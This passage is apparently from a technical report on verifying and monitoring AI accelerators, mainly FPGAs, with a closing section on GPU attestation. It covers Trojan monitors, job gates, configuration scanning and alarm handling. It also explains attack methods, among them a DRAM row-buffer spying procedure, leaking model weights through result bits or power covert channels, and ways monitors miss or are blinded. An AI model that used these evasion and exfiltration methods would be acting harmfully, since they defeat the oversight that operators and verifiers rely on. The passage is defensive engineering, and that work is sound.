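Paul and colleagues tested the monitor with an injector that disturbed random combinations of ten control signals at random ticks. They report that the monitor detected every fault. Their text gives about 295,000 runs, but their results table adds up to 18.9 million, so the sample size is unclear. One of the 1,024 possible combinations disturbs none of the signals, so the reported detection rate presumably covers only injections that had an effect.

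Adding detection increases slice use by 8.7% and energy use by 2% over the plain NTT, and adds no delay. The monitor doesn't check the data, so it would miss a Trojan that flips the sign of a result without changing the control signals. It may also fail if the Trojan is inside the monitor.

Usama and colleagues also check states and timing, but only when a verifier sends a challenge. The verifier can test the control logic, the arithmetic or both. In their worked example, an attacker changes the control signal for the "store" state from 100 to 001, which is the signal for increasing a counter. Any challenge that passes through that state reveals the change.

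A challenge puts the circuit into a chosen state, which would interrupt a job. To avoid this, Usama and colleagues propose loading a second copy of the circuit, transferring the contents of the registers and memory to it, testing the copy, and comparing its behaviour with the original's. An accelerator that already fills half the chip would leave little room for a second copy. The method also wouldn't expose a supplier's Trojan that is in both copies and in the design from which the verifier computes the expected answers.

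How often should the verifier send a challenge? If an attacker needs time $T_{\text{inject}}$ to alter the circuit and $T_{\text{execute}}$ to use it, Usama and colleagues recommend a frequency of

$$F = \frac{1}{T_{\text{inject}} + T_{\text{execute}}}$$

If an attacker needs 30 ms to load a circuit and 15 ms to copy some weights, the formula gives one challenge every 45 ms. This assumes that a challenge during loading would detect the change. If the change has no effect until loading finishes, the attacker could copy the weights between two challenges, so the verifier would need to send one every 15 ms.

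The test module for a small neural network took up little area but drew 65 mW, while the network drew 220 mW. Running challenges more often might therefore use more power than the module's small area suggests.

The table compares the detectors with known test conditions.

| Detector | Device | Test | Result | Added area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provelengios and colleagues | Stratix 10 | Power attack with 95 AES rounds | Clock stopped within 21 µs | Under 0.1% of the chip for sensors |
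| Magnetic sensor array | Custom 65 nm chip | Trojans in an AES circuit | Detected within 10 ms | Part of the silicon |
| Paul and colleagues | Artix-7 | Faults in an NTT's control signals | All detected | 8.7% of the NTT's slices |
| Usama and colleagues | Simulation | Five changes to an oscilloscope circuit | All detected | 6.7% of the circuit's lookup tables |

None of these tests measured detection on a working neural-network accelerator. Usama and colleagues built their neural network only to measure area and power. Moini and colleagues mention a study of attacks in which power-wasting circuits on a Stratix 10 failed to reduce a deep-learning accelerator's accuracy at a safe clock speed. That suggests such accelerators can tolerate some voltage disturbance, but it doesn't show how well a monitor could find hidden logic inside one.

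### Watching memory traffic

The memory port in the static region can count the bytes each job reads and writes. A job that multiplies two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices with one-byte entries, reading each input once and writing four-byte results, should read 2 MiB and write 4 MiB. A Trojan that copies the weights to another buffer would write an extra 1 MiB, and the port could detect it even if both buffers were within the permitted addresses. The expected totals depend on how the circuit divides up the matrices, so the builder should record them for each circuit and job size.

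A Trojan could avoid extra traffic by hiding the weights in the results, so the byte counts would still be correct. If it replaced the lowest bit of each result, one job would leak 128 KiB and eight jobs would leak the whole 1 MiB weight matrix. To catch this, a checker would have to recompute some results exactly, because a check that allowed small errors would miss the changed bits.

The order and timing of requests can reveal other activity. A DRAM chip stores data in rows, and each bank of rows keeps its most recently used row open in a buffer. Reading from the open row is quick, while switching to another row takes longer. A malicious tenant can exploit this in three steps:

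1. Read from a row of its own to open it.
2. Wait while another tenant works.
3. Read from the same row again and time the reply.

A slow reply to the spy's memory request suggests that the other tenant used a different row in the same bank. By timing many requests, the spy can record that tenant's memory activity without reading any of its data.

*Trusted Memory Access Monitoring (TMAM)*, by Chadalavada, Tambe and colleagues, presents a monitor for this attack on DDR4 memory. The monitor sits in the trusted part of a cloud FPGA and flags irregular bursts in the sequence of memory requests, without requiring changes to tenants' circuits. A matrix multiplier normally reads long runs of consecutive addresses, so repeated short reads from the same row should stand out. A circuit that looks up scattered entries in a table might also trigger the monitor, so a provider should measure false alarms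 on its own customers' workloads before relying on it.

### How many false alarms are acceptable

A monitor that checks 1,000 time windows a second makes 86.4 million decisions a day. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, it would raise about 86 false alarms a day. If a real activation happened once a year, the operator would have to find it among more than 31,000 false ones. To get fewer than one false alarm in 30 days, the rate $p$ has to satisfy

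$$p < \frac{1}{1{,}000 \times 86{,}400 \times 30} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 4 in 10 billion. Faster monitors need even lower rates. The Stratix 10 detector checks four regions every 5 µs, which makes 800,000 decisions a second, so its limit would be about 5 in 10 trillion. For a fleet of 1,000 accelerators with one false alarm a month between them, these limits would be 1,000 times lower.

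Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real events. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations gives one false alarm per million windows, and 6.15 gives about 4 in 10 billion. The higher threshold also reduces the chance of detecting hidden logic that shifts the reading by five standard deviations, from 60% to 12.5% per window. Real readings tend to include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the operator has to measure the false alarm rate.

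To be 95% confident that a monitor averages fewer than one false alarm every 30 days, an operator needs about 90 days of clean operation without an alarm. Ninety identical accelerators could accumulate that much operating time in one day, but such a short test wouldn't show the effects of ageing.

Another option is to raise an alarm only after two suspicious windows in a row. If errors were independent, this would cut the false alarm rate from one in a million per window to one in a trillion per pair, or about one false alarm in 32 years. In practice, errors often cluster because a burst of heavy work can last for many windows. This rule also misses events that fit into one window. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as an unusual voltage together with an unexpected memory transfer, is probably better because one harmless cause is less likely to produce both.

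### Temperature, ageing and new workloads

A monitor's baseline goes out of date as the chip ages. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) aged a Spartan-7 chip for 535 hours at 85°C, supplying 1.2 V instead of the usual 1.0 V. A ring oscillator slowed by 2.6%, from 202.3 to 197 MHz, and the reading from a time-to-digital converter (TDC) fell by 44%, from 58.0 to 32.4 steps. More than three-quarters of each change came in the first 100 hours.

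A 2.6% loss would use up more than a third of the margin between normal operation and a 93% threshold, so a harmless dip of about 4.5% would then set off the alarm. The TDC would need recalibrating long before the end of the test. The test used one chip under deliberately harsh conditions, so it doesn't show how fast sensors drift in normal service. Still, an operator could run a new accelerator under load for a while before collecting its baseline, since the early drift is the fastest.

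Temperature affects individual sensors differently. Cetin and colleagues put 79 TDCs on an Artix-7 and varied the temperature from 0°C to 80°C. At the same temperature, some sped up and others slowed down, so one correction for the whole chip wouldn't work. Provelengios and colleagues suggest measuring a threshold for each temperature in advance and using the chip's own thermometer to select the right one.

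That thermometer may fail too. After 36 hours in the ageing test, the Spartan-7's built-in sensor returned zero, which corresponds to −273.15°C, and no alarm went off. Cetin and colleagues therefore recommend a separate check for invalid or frozen readings. They also recommend recalibrating only under trusted conditions and within fixed limits. Without limits, an attacker could increase hidden activity a little each day until the monitor accepted it as normal.

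Workloads change much faster than temperature or age, so a monitor should keep a separate baseline for each approved circuit and type of job, and switch when either changes. A gate like WADJET already has the matrix sizes, so it could select the baseline. If a chip has two regions with the same circuit, the monitor could also run the same job in both and compare the readings. That would cancel much of the ordinary variation, but it wouldn't reveal a Trojan that is active in both regions.

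### Limiting leakage between regions

A tenant can use the same sensors to spy on its neighbours. *FPGA-Patch* (2023) describes how a tenant builds ring oscillators or TDCs in its own region, records the victim's power use through the shared supply and extracts secrets from the recording. According to *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020), runtime monitoring can detect only active attacks such as fault injection, so defences against passive attacks have to prevent the attacker's circuit from measuring anything useful.

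Circuits can also use the shared power supply to send messages deliberately. Moini and colleagues mention an experiment in which one circuit varied its power use and a TDC elsewhere on the same FPGA received data at 8 Mbit/s. At that rate, a Trojan could send 135 MB of weights to a cooperating circuit in 135 seconds without using the memory port.

Leaving unused fabric between regions reduces the leakage, since voltage disturbances weaken with distance. But the 95-round AES circuit on the Stratix 10 occupied 15% of the chip and lowered the voltage by more than 40 mV across almost half of it. Separate chips are safer, although Moini and colleagues cite a covert channel between two FPGAs on the same power supply.

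Cloud providers also restrict circuits that could act as sensors. Amazon's design software rejects ring oscillators made only from lookup tables. Provelengios and colleagues submitted two versions that included flip-flops, and both passed. Time-to-digital converters (TDCs) are harder to ban because they use the same carry chains as ordinary adders.

An active fence hides the victim's activity by wasting power between the victim's region and the attacker's. *Active Fences against Voltage-based Side Channels in Multi-Tenant FPGAs* places a group of ring oscillators there and controls them with a sensor. When the victim draws more power, the fence draws less, so the total stays roughly constant. The protected circuit needs no changes. *SHIELD* (2023) uses ring oscillators in a similar way to flatten the power trace of RSA encryption on a Zynq-7000.

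*Security of Cloud FPGAs* reports that active fences increase the number of power recordings an attacker needs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. An attack that took 10 seconds without a fence would take between 17 minutes and 2.8 hours with one. That may be long enough to protect an encryption key that changes every few minutes. Model weights can stay the same for months, so a fence alone would only delay their theft.

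A fence can also hide activity from the monitor. If a fence switches oscillators at random and causes three times as much noise as the sensor has on its own, the total is $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.2$ times the original, because independent noise adds in squares. The monitor then needs ten times as many readings, so the 2.5 ms average in the earlier example would take 25 ms.

A fence that flattens the power is worse, because it removes the change the monitor is looking for. If hidden logic starts to draw 50 mW, the fence might respond by switching off 20 oscillators of 2.5 mW each, and the voltage would hardly move. The monitor should therefore read the fence's settings along with the voltage, since the 20 missing oscillators reveal the extra power. With a random fence, the monitor could use the fence's random sequence to estimate the added noise and subtract it. Tenants must not see the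 settings or the random sequence, because they could use either to recover the signal the fence is meant to hide.

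## Combining the checks: cost, response to alarms and remaining gaps

An operator who wants all of these checks on one accelerator has to fit them onto a single chip, share one configuration port among them and decide what happens when one raises an alarm.

### A budget for one chip

The Zynq-7020 makes a good example because El-Hadedy built an accelerator and a job gate on it, and AMD's *Resource Utilization* (2023) gives the size of AMD's configuration scanner on the same chip. The chip has 53,200 lookup tables and 140 memory blocks. The last three parts in the table were measured on other chips, so their figures are only estimates for the Zynq-7020.

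| Part | Lookup tables | Memory blocks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 5,300 | 140 | Built on this chip |
| Job gate | 3,965 | 0 | Built on this chip |
| Configuration scanner, all options | 838 | 4.5 | AMD's estimate for this chip |
| Load checker, hash core and reference digests | 2,700 | 1 | Upper limit from a Virtex-II Pro |
| Memory address check, 16 ranges | 730 | Not reported | Zynq UltraScale+ |
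| Nine voltage sensors | 360 | 0 | Upper limit from a Stratix 10 |
| All checks together | About 8,600 | At least 5.5 | |

AMD's scanner is designed to detect radiation errors, not attacks, so the budget uses it as a proxy for the part of a hash monitor that reads the frames. The budget leaves out attestation because one of the chip's Arm processors could sign the reports in software.

The checks need about 16% of the lookup tables, which is more than the accelerator uses, but both fit. No memory blocks are free, because the accelerator already uses all 140. The builder would have to shrink the accelerator's buffers by six blocks, or about 4%. Using AMD's scanner without its optional features, which needs only three half-size blocks, would reduce the loss to three blocks.

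Even a design that fits may not run fast enough. El-Hadedy's chip runs at 125 MHz, so a signal has 8 ns to arrive, and the slowest path meets that limit with 0.048 ns to spare. Adding logic could force some wires onto longer routes and use up that margin. The builder might then have to slow the clock, making the overhead greater than the number of added lookup tables would indicate.

It would be much simpler to add up the percentages in the published papers, but the total would be meaningless. ShEF's protection for a register-only accelerator takes up 1.4% of the large cloud FPGA it was built for. The same 12,423 lookup tables would be 23% of the Zynq-7020. Some percentages aren't even shares of a chip, such as the 8.7% that Paul and colleagues report, which is relative to the circuit they protect. Adding percentages also counts shared parts twice, because the loader and the scanner can use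 the same hash core. El-Hadedy compares ten systems by their lookup-table counts but offers the counts only as context, because the systems protect different things. (One of the ten, on an Intel chip, counts a different kind of table.)

The other costs are harder to put in a table:

- **Job latency.** The gate adds about 10 µs per job, or 2.1 ms over the 210 jobs in one pass through El-Hadedy's language model. The accelerator works for roughly 220 ms in that pass, so the increase is about 1%. A second sealed message clears the accelerator's interrupt after each job, and El-Hadedy didn't time it separately.
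- **Power.** El-Hadedy's whole board draws 5.1 W with the gate in place, but he has no reading without it. A builder could set aside half a watt for the checks and then measure the board with each one on and off.
- **Engineering effort.** If the whitelist has twenty circuits for a 3 MB region, each one needs a source review, two matching builds, a load digest, about 75 readback digests, a mask, expected cycle and traffic counts, and a sensor baseline for each type of job. A change to the static region can mean redoing most of this for all twenty.

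None of these papers reports its effort in person-months. At a guess, a small team that already knows the chip would need about a year to get a first device accepted, partly because a false-alarm trial on one unit can take 90 days. Later versions should be quicker. For example, once someone has written the gate's properties, El-Hadedy's solver can prove them all again in about 15 seconds.

### Sharing the configuration port

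The loader and the scanner can't use the configuration port at the same time. At 400 MB/s, a 3 MB partial bitstream takes

$$\frac{3}{400} = 0.0075 \text{ seconds}$$

or 7.5 ms. Ten loads a second therefore take 75 ms, or 7.5% of the time available for scanning. In general, if the operator loads $r$ bitstreams of size $S$ each second through a port of speed $B$, the loads take up a share

$$u = \frac{rS}{B}$$

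of the port's time, and a scan that would take $T$ on its own takes $T/(1-u)$ on average. The 75 ms scan of a larger chip would become 81 ms. If all ten loads came one after another, though, the scanner would be blind for 75 ms, and at 133 loads a second it would never run.

The loader should also read a region back before connecting it, because Chaudhuri and colleagues showed that a bitstream can pass its check and then be corrupted on its way into the fabric. Each load then uses the port twice, which raises the share from 7.5% to 15%.

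On the Zynq-7020, the hash core is slower than the port, so it limits the speed. At 125 MHz, the 65-tick SHA-256 core handles about 123 MB/s. Hashing 3 MB takes 24 ms, so hashing it during both the load and readback takes 49 ms. At ten loads a second, the region would be out of service half the time. One load a second is more realistic for this chip and uses about 5% of the core's time. An uninterrupted scan of the chip's full configuration, which is about 4 MB, takes 33 ms.

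The builder also has to decide what controls the port. On the larger Zynq UltraScale+ chips, the processor keeps control of the configuration logic after start-up so that it can load partial bitstreams. According to AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC Considerations* (2025), the builder has to clear a bit in a processor register to give the scanner access. Software that can set this bit again could presumably stop the scan, so the register needs the same protection as the gate's reset. AMD's scanner for the Zynq-7000 has an idle state for sharing the port, and AMD lists faulty sharing among the usual reasons the scanner fails to start.

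A hostile host could also prevent the scanner from using the port by requesting one load after another. The loader should therefore limit the rate of loads and refuse new loads if the current scan is overdue.

### What each check covers

The table shows how each check handles the three kinds of unauthorised activation. "Detected later" means the check detects the activity only after it has started.

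| Check | Unapproved circuit | Unapproved job | Hidden logic in an approved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before whitelisting | Missed | Missed | Prevented if the reviewers find it |
| Digest check during loading | Prevented | Missed | Missed |
| Attestation | Detected later, if still loaded or in the load log | Missed | Missed |
| Repeated readback | Detected later, if the change lasts | Missed | Missed |
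| Job gate | Missed | Prevented | Missed |
| Address check at the memory port | Detected later, if it tries a forbidden address | Detected later, if it tries a forbidden address | Detected later, if it tries a forbidden address |
| Cycle and traffic counts | Detected later, if the counts change | Detected later, if the counts change | Detected later, if the counts change |
| Voltage sensors | Detected later, if it draws a lot of power | Missed | Detected later, if it draws a lot of power |

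"Prevented" in the loading row assumes that the loader checks the data before writing it and that nobody can bypass the loader through JTAG. If someone bypasses it, readback is the next check that could catch the change. Readback does not check working data. AMD's *Mitigation Approaches* (2025) tells designers to protect the contents of flip-flops and memories within the design, using error-correcting codes or duplicate circuits.

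The last column is the weakest. A Trojan that gets past the reviewers, uses only permitted addresses, changes no counts and draws little power would escape every check in the table. Statistical screening of bitstreams might flag some Trojans before approval. The circuit that Stahle-Smith and colleagues propose only observes the data on its way to the configuration controller, and a processor classifies the file afterwards. The circuit couldn't stop a load by itself, so the loader would have to keep the region disconnected until the processor had classified the file.

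No published system appears to combine all of these checks, although a company or government may have an undisclosed one. El-Hadedy compares eight systems, including WADJET, on five guarantees, and none provides all five. WADJET, for example, doesn't protect the accelerator's data. The comparison doesn't cover readback or voltage sensors, which a complete system would also need. El-Hadedy also cites a review of 27 protected environments built on chips with both a processor and an FPGA, which found that most serve a single feature or application. Webb's monitor combines readback, authenticated loading and challenges from a verifier, but it has no job gate or physical sensors.

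A builder would therefore have to integrate parts that nobody has tested together. El-Hadedy's gate is one of the easier parts to add because it works with an unmodified accelerator and does not change the data paths.

### Responding to an alarm

AMD's *Applications* (2025) recommends a supervisory function that reads the scanner's reports and decides whether to reset the application or reconfigure the chip. If the host may be hostile, this supervisor should run in the static region or on a separate board. The table compares the supervisor's options on the Zynq-7020 with a 3 MB region.

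| Response | Time to take effect | Lost service | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Immediate | None | Preserves it, but the activity continues |
| Stop new jobs | Immediate, but a running job may need another 1–2 ms | New work on the accelerator | Preserves the configuration |
| Disconnect the region and stop its clock | A few clock ticks | The current job and new work | Preserves the configuration and usually the registers |
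| Reload the region | About 50 ms, including both hashes | The region, until it passes | Overwrites the region |
| Clear the device | Seconds, if the weights must be loaded again | Everything on the chip | Erases the whole fabric, including the monitor's own records |

The gate needs its own stop signal to block new jobs, because the host may still hold unused sealed jobs after the authority stops approving jobs.

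Clearing the device also interrupts scanning. AMD's *Start Up Latency* gives 127 ms for its scanner to boot on several UltraScale chips and another 52 to 109 ms to initialise. The chip should run no jobs during these 0.18 to 0.24 seconds.

#### Saving the evidence

The supervisor should disconnect the region and read it back before reloading it, because a reload destroys evidence an investigator would want, namely which frames changed and what the registers held. Reading 3 MB takes 7.5 ms at the port's full speed. The supervisor should encrypt the copy and save it where the host cannot reach it, since the flip-flops may contain a customer's data. A copy that includes the static region may also contain the gate's key.

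When someone seems to be opening the case to steal a key, speed matters more than evidence, and the chip should erase the key at once. Cetin and colleagues point out that an alarm alone doesn't show that the key has been erased. A circuit that needs a clock tick to erase the key will fail if the clock has stopped. They recommend sensing and erasing circuits that work without the clock, and judging them by the longest time from disturbance to erasure. The supervisor should also check that the response worked, for example by confirming that a disconnected region has stopped making memory requests.

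#### Alarms that an attacker wants

An attacker might trigger alarms to interrupt the service or to make the chip erase evidence. If clearing and restarting the device takes ten seconds, an attacker who can trigger one alarm a minute can keep it offline a sixth of the time.

The response should therefore depend on who could have caused the alarm and how much harm is likely:

- The host can send as many bad jobs as it likes, so the gate should reject each one, log it and carry on.
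- A neighbouring tenant can disturb a voltage sensor. The supervisor could pause new jobs and start a scan straight away, and stop a region's clock only if the drop is large enough to threaten a crash.
- A digest mismatch in an unmasked frame has few harmless causes apart from radiation. The supervisor should disconnect the region, save the frames and reload it.
- A mismatch in the static region puts the monitor itself in doubt, so the operator should clear the device and attest it again.

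Repeated alarms of the same kind should go to a person, because an automatic response that runs a hundred times a day is probably helping the attacker.

#### When the verifier is unreachable

A broken network connection could be an accident or an owner's attempt to avoid inspection. In the system of Papalamprou and colleagues, the verifier sends the bitstream's key only after a successful report, so a broken connection would prevent a new circuit from starting but presumably wouldn't stop one that is already running.

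The operator could allow a grace period when the network connection fails, but a dishonest owner could then cut the cable whenever they wanted to work unobserved. The authority would also have to approve the jobs for that period in advance. At the speed of El-Hadedy's accelerator, ten minutes of work needs more than half a million sealed jobs. A grace period of perhaps a few seconds would cover brief network faults with far fewer sealed jobs. In a longer outage, the accelerator should finish its current job and wait.

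### Gaps that no single check closes

#### Time between check and use

Even if each check works correctly, the host can swap circuits between one check and the next. Suppose the verifier confirms that multiplier A is loaded, and the authority seals a job for it. The host then loads approved circuit B and submits the job. The loader accepts B because its digest is on the whitelist, and the gate accepts the job because its tag is valid. But the register that holds a matrix size in A might hold an output address in B, so B could write its output to an address that the authority never approved.

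The authority could prevent this by tying each job to a circuit. If $d$ is the digest of the intended circuit, it would seal the job as

$$(C, T) = \mathrm{Seal}_K(e \,\|\, s,\; s \,\|\, d,\; J)$$

The gate would take $d$ from the loader rather than the host, so the tag would fail if a different circuit was present. The loader would also have to refuse to replace a circuit during a job. This is a small change to El-Hadedy's format, but no one has published a test of it.

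Changes that bypass the loader are still possible between scans. For sensitive work, the operator could hold back a job's results until the chip has passed a complete scan that began after the job ended. On the example chip this would take up to 65 ms. The scan would catch a lasting change but not one an attacker had already reversed.

#### The monitor itself

AMD describes three ways to check that its scanner for the Zynq-7000 and similar chips is still working. A heartbeat signal pulses while the scan is running. If the chip's separate CRC signal indicates an error, the scanner should begin a correction within one second. The supervisor can also send a status command and expect a reply within one second. AMD suggests sending this command about once a minute, since sending it every second could slow down error handling. With the status command alone, a failure could go unnoticed for about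 61 seconds, enough time for nearly 1,900 normal scans of the example chip, but the heartbeat would reveal a stopped scan sooner.

The monitor occupies ordinary fabric, so radiation can damage it as well. AMD's *Solution Reliability* (2025) explains how to estimate its failure rate in failures per billion hours. At an illustrative rate of 20, a fleet of 1,000 accelerators would have one monitor failure about every 5.7 years, which is rare enough to tolerate if the supervisor detects each failure.

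An attacker who has altered the monitor can easily produce a regular heartbeat. The verifier should therefore send challenges whose answers depend on the latest scan, as in Webb's system, and the start-up checks have to protect the circuit that answers them.

#### Stolen keys

A thief can do different things with each key, so the operator shouldn't use one key for several purposes.

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | What limits the damage |
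|---|---|---|
| Job gate's key | Approve any job | A new key after every restart |
| Chip's attestation key | Forge reports from that chip | A different key in every chip |
| Whitelist approver's key | Help to approve a malicious circuit | Two required signatures and an expiry date |
| Key that signs start-up bitstreams | Replace the static region, including the monitor | Offline storage and a way to cancel the key |

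Each additional copy of a key gives attackers another opportunity to steal it. In Papalamprou and colleagues' system, the provider installs a secret key in each FPGA and also gives it to the verifier's server, so at least three parties hold or handle the key. Someone who broke into that server might obtain the keys of every FPGA it checks.

The authority can also look for signs that someone has stolen the gate's key. The gate could keep a running digest of the jobs it accepts, like the loader's log of circuits. If the digest doesn't match the jobs that the authority sealed and the host reports submitting, someone else may have approved a job. El-Hadedy's gate has no such log, and software can't read its highest accepted sequence number, so a builder would need to add the log and a register for reading it.

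#### Physical tampering

The sensors on the chip protect only partly against physical attacks. Cetin and colleagues note that a sensor may not be exposed to the same disturbance as the logic next to it. Adding more sensors helps less if they all share a power supply, clock or alarm wire. An inspector should therefore also rely on protection outside the chip, such as a sealed case, disabled debugging connectors and unannounced visits.

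### If the root of trust fails

Researchers have found flaws in the bitstream protection of several generations of Xilinx chips. Attackers can use these flaws to read protected bitstreams or load their own. No update can remove the flaws from existing chips, and the vendor's remedies are mostly settings and advice.

Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020) write in *The Unpatchable Silicon* that Xilinx confirmed a flaw in its 7-Series chips one day after they reported it in September 2019. Xilinx said that a fix would require new silicon and planned an advisory for customers. The newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips don't have this flaw. Watson (2021), in *FPGAs*, quotes the advisory's claim that the attack is about as complex as known attacks based on power measurements. He considers this attack easier and cheaper, so he advises designers to take it seriously.

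UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips have a different flaw, which affects RSA authentication. Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024) say in *JustSTART* that owners can prevent attackers from exploiting it by enabling both encryption and authentication. The Zynq UltraScale+ also has a weakness in its encryption-only start-up mode, for which Xilinx recommends a mode that checks an RSA signature as well.

However, encryption can interfere with the runtime scan. *GRACIDIT* (2026), a study of signal delays in Zynq UltraScale+ chips, uses unencrypted bitstreams because encrypted ones disable readback. Ender, Moradi and Paar report that on 7-Series chips, encryption blocks readback through the external connections but not through the internal port. *GRACIDIT* doesn't make this distinction, so a builder should test internal readback on the exact chip and settings before choosing a design. If internal readback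 doesn't work, the builder has to choose between the runtime scan and the vendor's encryption-based remedy. An accelerator in a guarded building might do without encryption, but one that strangers can reach probably needs it more than the scan.

A root of trust can also fail because its designer put it in rewritable hardware. Watson describes a Cisco router whose root of trust was an FPGA, and whose update program didn't authenticate new bitstreams. An attacker who gained control of the router's software could rewrite the FPGA that was supposed to check that software. The first check should be in fixed hardware, with the rewritable monitor above it.

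Watson also mentions guidelines from the US standards agency NIST for firmware that can protect itself, detect unauthorised changes and recover from them. Recovery is difficult once the root of trust has failed, because the attacker may have forged every later report. The verifier should stop accepting reports from the affected chips, and the operator should replace the keys they held. If no setting prevents the flaw, the operator has to replace the chips or restrict physical and network access to them tightly enough to make the flaw hard to exploit.

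### An acceptance test

Before an accelerator goes into service, an assessor should try to make each check fail. These tests use the Zynq-7020 example, so another device would need different time limits.

| Test | What the assessor does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Altered frames | Changes one unmasked bit at 300 random places, in both the static and the reconfigurable region | The monitor reports the correct block every time, within 70 ms if no load interrupts the scan and 120 ms if one does |
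| Writes outside a region | Sends partial bitstreams that start inside the region and run past its end, and others with forbidden commands | The loader rejects them all, and readback shows no change outside the region |
| Old versions | Submits a withdrawn circuit with a valid signature, then an old whitelist, before and after a power cut | The loader refuses both each time |
| Repeated jobs | Resends used jobs, jobs out of order and jobs saved from before a restart | No write reaches the accelerator, and the next new job runs without a restart |
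| Sensor drift | Varies the temperature over the permitted range, lowers the readings by 2.6%, then supplies frozen and zero readings | Normal drift causes no alarm, a test attack still does, and the supervisor reports invalid readings within one second |
| Loss of the verifier | Cuts the connection before, during and after a report | No new circuit starts, jobs stop when the grace period ends, and the verifier rejects old reports after reconnection |
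| Recovery | Triggers every response in turn, including a full clear | The saved evidence is readable, old jobs fail, the scanner is running, a new report passes, and a test job gives the right result within ten seconds |

If the monitor detects all 300 altered frames, the assessor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such changes. This is weak evidence about a clever attacker, who wouldn't choose frames at random. The assessor should therefore add some changes that leave the CRC and error-correcting codes valid, so that only the hash can detect them. Changing a few masked bits, which the monitor is expected to miss, also helps confirm where its blind spots are.

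AMD's *IP Design Checklist* (2025) says that most users would run the UltraScale version of its scanner in a mode that can also inject errors, which makes error-injection tests easy. The operator should turn injection off afterwards because it changes the live configuration. A supplier's own test is no substitute for the operator's. Design & Reuse's *GRSCRUB*, a vendor white paper, reports that a configuration monitor corrected every fault injected into a Kintex UltraScale, but those faults imitated the effects of radiation rather than an attack.

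For the repeated jobs, the assessor should record traffic on the accelerator's bus with separate equipment instead of relying on the gate's status register. The test should also include the cases that El-Hadedy's hardware tests left out, such as shortened jobs and bus errors. An update to the static region can affect any of these results, so the operator should repeat the whole test after each update. When the operator adds a new circuit to the whitelist, it's probably enough to repeat the tests for altered frames, old versions and sensor drift.

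## Applying these checks to AI data centres

Few AI data centres could run that acceptance test on their main accelerators, because most of those are GPUs or other chips with fixed circuits, such as Google's TPUs. FPGAs have narrower roles. Microsoft has used them in its search engine and cloud, Papalamprou and colleagues tested an AI analytics accelerator for mobile networks on them, and El-Hadedy ran a small language model on one. Their share of AI computing in 2026 is uncertain but probably very small, because an FPGA needs far more silicon than a custom chip to do the same arithmetic.

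### What to measure on a GPU

A GPU's user can't load a bitstream, so there are no frames to hash. The table shows the nearest equivalents.

| On an FPGA | On a GPU | Where a measurement can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration frames | Firmware and security settings | The GPU's own signed report |
| Approved circuit | Programs that run on the GPU | The CPU's report on the software it has loaded |
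| Job | Commands from the driver | Logs kept by trusted software |
| Model weights | Model weights | A hash computed by trusted software |
| Permitted connections | Links to other GPUs and servers | Reports from switches and network cards |

NVIDIA's current products provide the first measurement and help with the last. The other three depend mostly on software that runs on the CPU.

### What the GPU signs

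NVIDIA introduced confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's code and data from the server's owner, with its Hopper GPUs, and kept it in the later Blackwell generation. The GPU has to work with an Intel or AMD CPU that can isolate a virtual machine (a complete software environment that shares the server with others). Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the mode starts, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, add some details from tests on an H100, a Hopper GPU:

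1. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware and refuses to run any other firmware.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on session keys. These encrypt the data that crosses the PCI Express bus.
3. The GPU answers a nonce with signed measurements. The signing key derives from a secret in the chip's fuses.
4. A verifier checks the signature and nonce, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
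5. If everything matches, the customer's programs can run.

According to NVIDIA, the measurements cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the chip's state at start-up and during operation, the microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU, and some proprietary data. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier learns from them, such as the firmware version, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is possible. None of the claims concerns the customer's programs, weights or data.

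The attestation report doesn't seem to cover even the driver. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user loaded a modified driver and the GPU still passed. A reply explains that the check covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself. The user's test supports this explanation, although it comes from a forum reply and not a specification.

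A failed check doesn't always mean tampering. NVIDIA can repair some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the measurements. NVIDIA warned that drivers older than version 550.127.05 didn't recognise these repairs, so a repaired GPU could fail attestation.

Much of this system is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer how it works by intercepting messages between the software and the GPU. They couldn't establish which of two processors on the chip signs the report, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents name different ones. They point out that both processors are inside the trusted boundary, so the answer doesn't affect security. Still, the uncertainty shows how much a verifier has to take on trust from NVIDIA.

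### Approved firmware and unapproved work

Suppose one customer rents a GPU to analyse medical scans, and another rents an identical one to train a model that an international agreement forbids. If both GPUs have the same firmware and settings, both pass the same check. Checking only firmware and settings is like attesting only the static region of an FPGA, which leaves out the logic loaded into the reconfigurable region.

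The verifier can use the CPU's report to distinguish the two customers. *C8s* (2026) describes a system for running packaged programs across many servers, in which the CPU signs a digest of the firmware, the operating system and the deployed workload. The verifier checks this together with the GPU's report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Blackwell systems the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation succeeds.

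A digest of the software may still not identify the work. A general-purpose training program that reads its settings and data later has the same digest whether it trains a permitted model or a forbidden one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a remedy from the company EQTY Lab. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the initial software, and a session key then signs any code or data loaded afterwards. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. This method can support a true claim, but it can't prevent a violation, because the developer could do the forbidden work on another machine without the logging software.

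None of these checks provides single-use job approvals like WADJET's. NVIDIA's encryption uses a counter to stop the host from replaying messages to the GPU, but whoever controls the software inside the virtual machine can start any job.

### Links between chips

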